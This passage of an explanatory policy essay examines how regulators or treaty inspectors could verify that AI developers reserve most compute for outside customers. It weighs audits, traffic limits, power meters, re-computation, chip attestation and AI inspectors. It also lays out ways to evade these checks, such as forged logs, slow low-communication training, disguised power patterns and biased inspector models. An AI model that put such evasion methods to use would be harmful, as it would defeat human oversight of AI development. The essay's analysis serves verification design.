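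With an employee's access, an auditor could check a monthly report in four steps:

1. Count the chips that the company owns or rents, using purchase records, leases and electricity bills, and work out how many chip-hours they could supply in the month.
2. Add up the jobs and idle time in the company's scheduling logs, and compare the sum with that total.
3. Pick random chip-hours that the company lists as external inference, and find the customer requests that those chips were answering.
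4. Match the requests to accounts, invoices and payments, and ask some of the customers to confirm their usage from their own records.

The first two steps test whether the company has declared all its compute. The third tests whether the chips were doing inference, and the fourth whether the customers are real.

The sample can be fairly small. If a fraction *p* of the claimed chip-hours is false and the auditor checks *n* of them, then

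chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10 of the 70 claimed units are false, *p* is about 14%, and 30 checks have a 99% chance of finding a false one. If only 1% of the claims are false, the auditor needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. The auditor should sample chip-hours rather than requests, because a few very large false requests would be hard to find among millions of short, genuine ones.

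This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a false claim when checking it. The company writes its own logs, so it could record a training job as a customer's request. The forgery would pass the third step but should fail the fourth, since no customer would have a matching record. For free users, the auditor would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as where their traffic comes from.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

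A company that forges its logs needs employees who are willing to help or keep quiet. An insider could expose any of the three kinds of cheating. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify the shares, even without auditors, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, rates whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use. It rates their effectiveness as less certain, because that depends on how many accomplices a scheme needs and how loyal they are. Suppose that hiding 10 units takes 20 people, and that each has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that somebody reports it is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With only five people, it is 23%. AI agents could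 reduce the chance of a report, because fewer people need to know about experiments when agents write the code and launch them.

The penalty also has to be large compared with what the company gains. The FRONTIER Act does not set a minimum share for outside customers, but its fine of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, suggests what legislators consider severe. Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on compute in early 2026, so a tenth of its compute cost about $1.8 billion. With a 64% chance of getting caught, a company of that size would expect to pay about $234 million in fines for hiding $1.8 billion of compute. A regulator would need much larger fines, personal penalties for executives, or the power to switch off some of the company's chips.

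### What outside auditors see now

The best precedent for this kind of access comes from the evaluator METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR also drew on a separate exercise in which a red team, people who deliberately look for weaknesses, worked inside Anthropic.

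METR was investigating whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without permission, not how the companies divided their compute. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the access unprecedented, but the terms would be too weak to enforce a minimum share. A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. It could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they mattered to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, such as sometimes leaving out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor important to the assessment.

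The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a developer that had missed a 70% minimum would leave such a scheme, so a regulator would need a legal right to enter and publish what it found.

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an auditor by December 31. Each auditor is to "monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also agreed to set up controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

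*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments with deadlines, none of which concerns how a company uses its compute. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Unless a company agrees to more, its auditor will have no reason to find out whether 40% or 70% of its compute serves customers. Appointing auditors now could still save time later, because these companies will have done some of the vetting and negotiating over access that the AI Futures Project recommends before any limit on compute takes effect.

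### Finding undeclared compute

An agreement between the United States and China would be much harder to check, because neither government could take the other's companies to court or count on finding a whistleblower. IFP warns that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to use drastic methods such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

Baker and colleagues separate declared uses of compute from undeclared ones, which may be extra work in a known data centre or any work in an unreported one. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap network cables, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. A government that combined several of these might catch a cheat who got past one of them.

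The study covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. That would include the final training of a frontier model, but a limit on research also has to cover experiments, which use most of the research compute and are often much smaller.

IFP suggests looking for unreported data centres using satellite images, infrared sensors that pick up waste heat, intercepted communications, informants, and records of who bought which chips. Most of these reveal where chips are and how many there might be, but provide little evidence of whether the chips are serving customers.

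The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic. It says governments can verify both the amount of compute and its division between training and inference, either now or in the near future. The amount is easier to verify because chips are physical objects and only a few companies have very large numbers of them. The same chips do both training and inference, which makes the division harder to verify.

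### Why training needs more communication

Training requires more data to pass between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, than inference does. To train a large model, a developer puts copies of it on many racks, and each copy processes different text. At each step, every copy calculates a gradient, a list of proposed adjustments to every parameter. The racks have to combine their gradients before the next step, or the copies will end up with different parameters. During inference, each rack handles its own customers' requests and doesn't need data from the other racks.

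Google's numbers from 2025 show how little data inference needs. The company processed about 480 trillion tokens a month, and late in the year it had the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s. At about 100 to a rack, that makes 30,000 racks. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so

480 trillion tokens ÷ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 185 million tokens per second

185 million tokens per second ÷ 30,000 racks ≈ 6,000 tokens per rack per second

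At a little over three bytes per token, 6,000 tokens per second is about 20 kilobytes per second. Many of Google's chips were doing other work, so the racks that served customers must have handled more than this average. But even ten times the average would be only 200 kilobytes per second, less than a home internet connection can carry.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the two kinds of work for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. It assumes that a group of 72 chips running at full speed produces up to 10,000 tokens per chip per second. At two bytes per token, the group would send about 1.4 megabytes per second.

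A gradient for the same model takes up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the group has to send one gradient and receive another during each ten-second training step, it needs a bandwidth of about 270 gigabytes per second, nearly 200,000 times as much as for inference.

A verifier could therefore allow inference but obstruct training by limiting the traffic between racks. At 1 megabyte per second, sending one of these gradients would take about 15 days, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of steps.

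Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four older Nvidia chips, divided between two machines. Ordinary training produced 1 to 3 gigabytes per second of traffic between the machines, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes per second, leaving little margin below their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second. Loading a finished model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading.

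The monitor records the amount of traffic but not its content, which protects customers' privacy. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install it in a few weeks. However, in this version the software runs on the developer's own machines, and they admit that a developer could easily make it report false numbers. The engineering firm Amodo has built a version that limits traffic in separate network hardware, which should be harder to fake.

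### Training with less communication

Developers can also train with less communication. With a method called DiLoCo, each copy of the model trains alone for hundreds of steps before the copies merge their updates. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with 500 steps between merges, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training because every merge caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

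A developer could avoid the bursts by sending the data slowly. Suppose it trains the 671-billion-parameter model with 500 steps between merges and compresses each update a hundredfold. Each group of chips then has to send 13.4 gigabytes per merge, which takes 3.7 hours at 1 megabyte per second. The 500 steps take 1.4 hours, so if the chips send one update while working on the next, the limit slows training by less than a factor of three. Nobody has shown that this works with thousands of copies of a frontier model, but the margin is much smaller than the factor of 200,000 suggests.

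The limit is a greater obstacle to training larger models. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that, if traffic were restricted, secretly training a model with 60 trillion parameters would take at least 350 times as many chips or as much time. Lucid Computing sells verification technology, so it has an interest in a high estimate. But the calculation above, applied to a model of that size, shows training slowing by a factor of about 240, so the company's estimate is plausible.

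Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for this method, because generating rollouts is inference. Generating them takes about 77% of the compute if a developer trains on one rollout in ten, and 95% if it trains on one in 57. A government that had hidden 5% of its compute could generate rollouts in its monitored data centres and train on the best ones using its hidden chips. A developer under a 70% minimum would not need to hide any chips, because it could do the training with the 30% it is allowed to use for other things.

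The limit would still cause the developer some trouble. The model changes as it learns, so the developer would have to keep sending new versions to the chips that generate rollouts. Sending the whole model would take 15 days, though sending compressed changes might take only a few hours. Discarding 56 of every 57 rollouts may also slow learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, and they warn that the limit may not work against it. Generating synthetic data would be easier still, because a finished model can produce it without any updates.

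### Power readings, re-computation, secure chips and AI inspectors

A verifier can use power meters to check for undeclared work in a known data centre. The verifier estimates how much electricity the declared jobs should use and compares the estimate with the meter reading. If customer requests should take 20 megawatts and the data centre is using 26, the developer has to explain the difference. The pattern of power use over time may also suggest whether the chips are doing training or inference.

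Such estimates are still imprecise, since the power a job uses depends on how efficiently the software runs. A developer can also disguise the pattern of power use. In one informal experiment, a chip trained a small neural network while its power use traced the outline of a reclining man. The software did this by changing the order and size of the calculations. A developer could presumably use the same method to make training look like a normal day of customer traffic.

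Re-computation tests whether the declared model produced the declared outputs. The developer first gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of the model and its software, so it cannot swap them later without being detected. Devices on the network cables record what goes into and out of the chips. The verifier picks some of these records at random, runs the same inputs through the same model on a separate cluster, and compares the results. The separate cluster can be small, because a verifier that re-runs one output in 10,000 has a better than 99% chance of catching at least one fake if the developer has faked 50,000 outputs.

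The comparison is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results each time it runs on the same input. Chips may add numbers in a different order, and the resulting differences in rounding occasionally change a word. If the verifier accepts small differences, the developer can hide information in them. Software that makes results exactly repeatable exists, but every data centre under the agreement would have to use it.

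Re-computation is also more useful against reinforcement learning than traffic limits are. If an agreement permits only models on an approved list, rollouts from a model that is still learning will not match any of them. Re-computation doesn't help against synthetic data, because an approved model can write training material as easily as it can answer customers.

Hardware attestation lets a verifier check what software a chip has loaded. When the chip starts, it takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that only the chip holds. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. Nvidia's chips already have a version of this, called Confidential Computing, which cloud customers use to protect their data.

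Baker and colleagues think that attestation could eventually reveal more about what a chip does than any other method. But both governments would have to trust the company that made the chip and its keys, and China has little reason to trust an American one. Existing chips may also be too insecure, in which case governments would have to replace them. The AI Futures Project thinks attestation could be useful sooner within one country, because a company would have to physically tamper with its own data centres to defeat it.

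An AI inspector would be a model that both sides trust. It would read a developer's confidential logs or code, give a very short answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped. It could examine far more material than a human team, and unlike a power meter it could consider what the work was for. Each side would need to be sure that the other had not trained the inspector to overlook something.

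IFP considers none of these technologies mature and reckons that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification.

### Inference-only data centres in *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from 2026 by the AI Futures Project, combines several of these methods. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. They convert existing data centres so that the centres can do inference but not train large models. Engineers remove the fast network that connects the racks for training and limit the traffic on the slower network that carries customers' requests. Taps copy this traffic so that inspectors can re-run a sample of it. The inspectors also have each rack's memory wiped regularly, so that a developer can't build up training progress between checks.

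These measures make up for one another's weaknesses. A developer that trains slowly to stay under the traffic limit would lose its progress at the next wipe. If it tried to send that progress out before the wipe, the data would not match any approved model's output.

The hardware is not ready. In a first test by Amodo, wiping one rack in a way that an outsider could verify took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. A data centre could not stop serving customers for a day each time it had to be wiped. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists other open problems. For example, a tap that splits the light in a fibre-optic cable may leave the signal too weak to use, and it is unclear whether factories could make enough taps in time. Cankaya suggests starting with a demonstration of one inference-only data centre.

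IFP has proposed a programme that would lead to something similar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run an AI Verification Consortium with industry. The consortium would first give engineers chips to experiment on, because a single rack can cost more than $3 million. It would offer prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as identifying a workload from its power use. Later it would help build a data centre where outsiders could verify all the work.

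The most interesting part is a contest in which each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being detected, or for proving that another team had broken one. This would reveal weaknesses that a cooperative test like Sarbakysh and Moskvin's can't, because their "cheating" developer used a standard method and didn't try to fool the monitor.

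IFP would also have DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, build complete prototypes. DARPA's predecessor did similar work in Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests. But synthetic data looks much like any other text, so it is harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground or leaves radioactive traces.

### Matching answers to customers

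Even if all of this technology worked, inspectors would not know whether the developer had met a minimum for external inference. They would know that a data centre had run only approved models and had trained nothing, but the same model on the same chips could have been generating synthetic data for the developer's next model.

The table shows which claim each method tests and how ready it is.

| Method | All compute declared? | Inference, not training? | Real outside customer? | Readiness |
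|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors, logs and invoices | Partly | Yes | Yes | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | If somebody talks | If somebody talks | If somebody talks | Usable now |
| Satellites and chip sales records | Yes, roughly | No | No | Usable now |
| Traffic limits | No | For large training runs | No | Small prototypes |
| Power readings | In known data centres | Partly | No | Early research |
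| Re-computation | No | Yes, for recorded outputs | No | Early prototypes |
| Hardware attestation | No | Yes, if the chip is secure | No | Basic version exists |
| AI inspectors | Partly | Yes | Possibly | Proposed |

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that an agreement between rival countries would require verifying more than totals such as the fraction of compute that goes to training. Its design would identify each forward pass and record which hardware performed it and when. A model performs about one forward pass for every token it writes, so a 500-token answer would produce about 500 records.

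A regulator could use records of forward passes to connect answers to customers. The customer's software would sign each request with a secret key that the developer doesn't have. The developer would store the signature with the records of the forward passes used to answer the request. At the end of the month, an auditor would count only the forward passes that had a valid signature. To invent a customer, the developer would then have to get somebody else to make a key and send requests.

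This would not expose sham customers, such as a real company that a developer pays to generate rollouts, because their signatures would be genuine. The auditor would also have to check what data, code and results the developer gets back from its customers. The access an employee has to the company is more useful for that than any device in the data centre.

Signatures, times and token counts don't reveal what customers write, so this kind of matching is fairly private. An auditor would still learn which companies use AI and how much, which some of them consider a trade secret. Re-computation is more intrusive because the verifier needs the actual requests and answers. An inspector checking whether a customer was doing research for the developer might have to read the requests and answers too.

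*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the taps in *AI 2040: Plan A* would give governments physical access to unencrypted AI conversations in a world where most work and much of private life depend on AI. *Plan A* does reserve some computing for customers whose data nobody keeps, but only up to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. It allows up to 100 million with a weaker guarantee and up to 100 billion with none. *Is it Actually a Deal?* also points out that nothing would force a government to respect the guarantees once the taps were in place.

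One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing had the strong guarantee, and that surveillance could be worse without any agreement. Accepting a larger share is a real concession, but it would leave inspectors with less to check. A domestic regulator could avoid much of the problem by using billing records and signatures, and asking to read conversations only when it had grounds for suspicion.

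### What the parties would still have to trust

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* disputes the claim by the scenario's supporters that its verification system is "trustless", meaning that neither country would have to take the other's word for anything. Somebody has to declare how much compute each country has at the start, and every later percentage depends on that number. The parties would also have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work, and whoever settles disputes. Friedman notes that the system is meant to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, although by the scenario's own assessment, much of the essential work has not started or is behind schedule.

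Friedman is right about the starting declaration. If a country has 110 units and declares 100, perfect monitoring of the 100 won't reveal the other 10. The classification rules are just as important. A device may accurately record that a chip ran a coding agent for an American software company, but somebody has to decide whether that company counts as an outside customer if the developer owns 15% of it.

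A government can deal with some of this by law within its own country. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible without new technology, because companies would fear legal action. A regulator can demand purchase records, question employees under oath and punish false declarations. If people who cheat might go to prison, the regulator doesn't need a monitoring device that is impossible to fool. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough for domestic rules.

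Legal penalties work better against false records than against disputed classifications. If a developer deletes 10 units from its inventory, a prosecutor can compare the inventory with the invoices for the chips. But a developer that reports all its chips and counts a company it partly owns as an outside customer can argue in court that it followed the law as written. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness in its treatment of shared costs. Legislators would have to settle such questions in advance.

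Purely domestic enforcement also leaves foreign developers free to continue, which IFP gives as its main reason for developing the technology anyway. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, AI Futures Project leader Daniel Kokotajlo called for engineers to develop kits for converting data centres to inference only, and for policymakers to pursue domestic limits in the meantime, such as reserving 80% of compute for customers.
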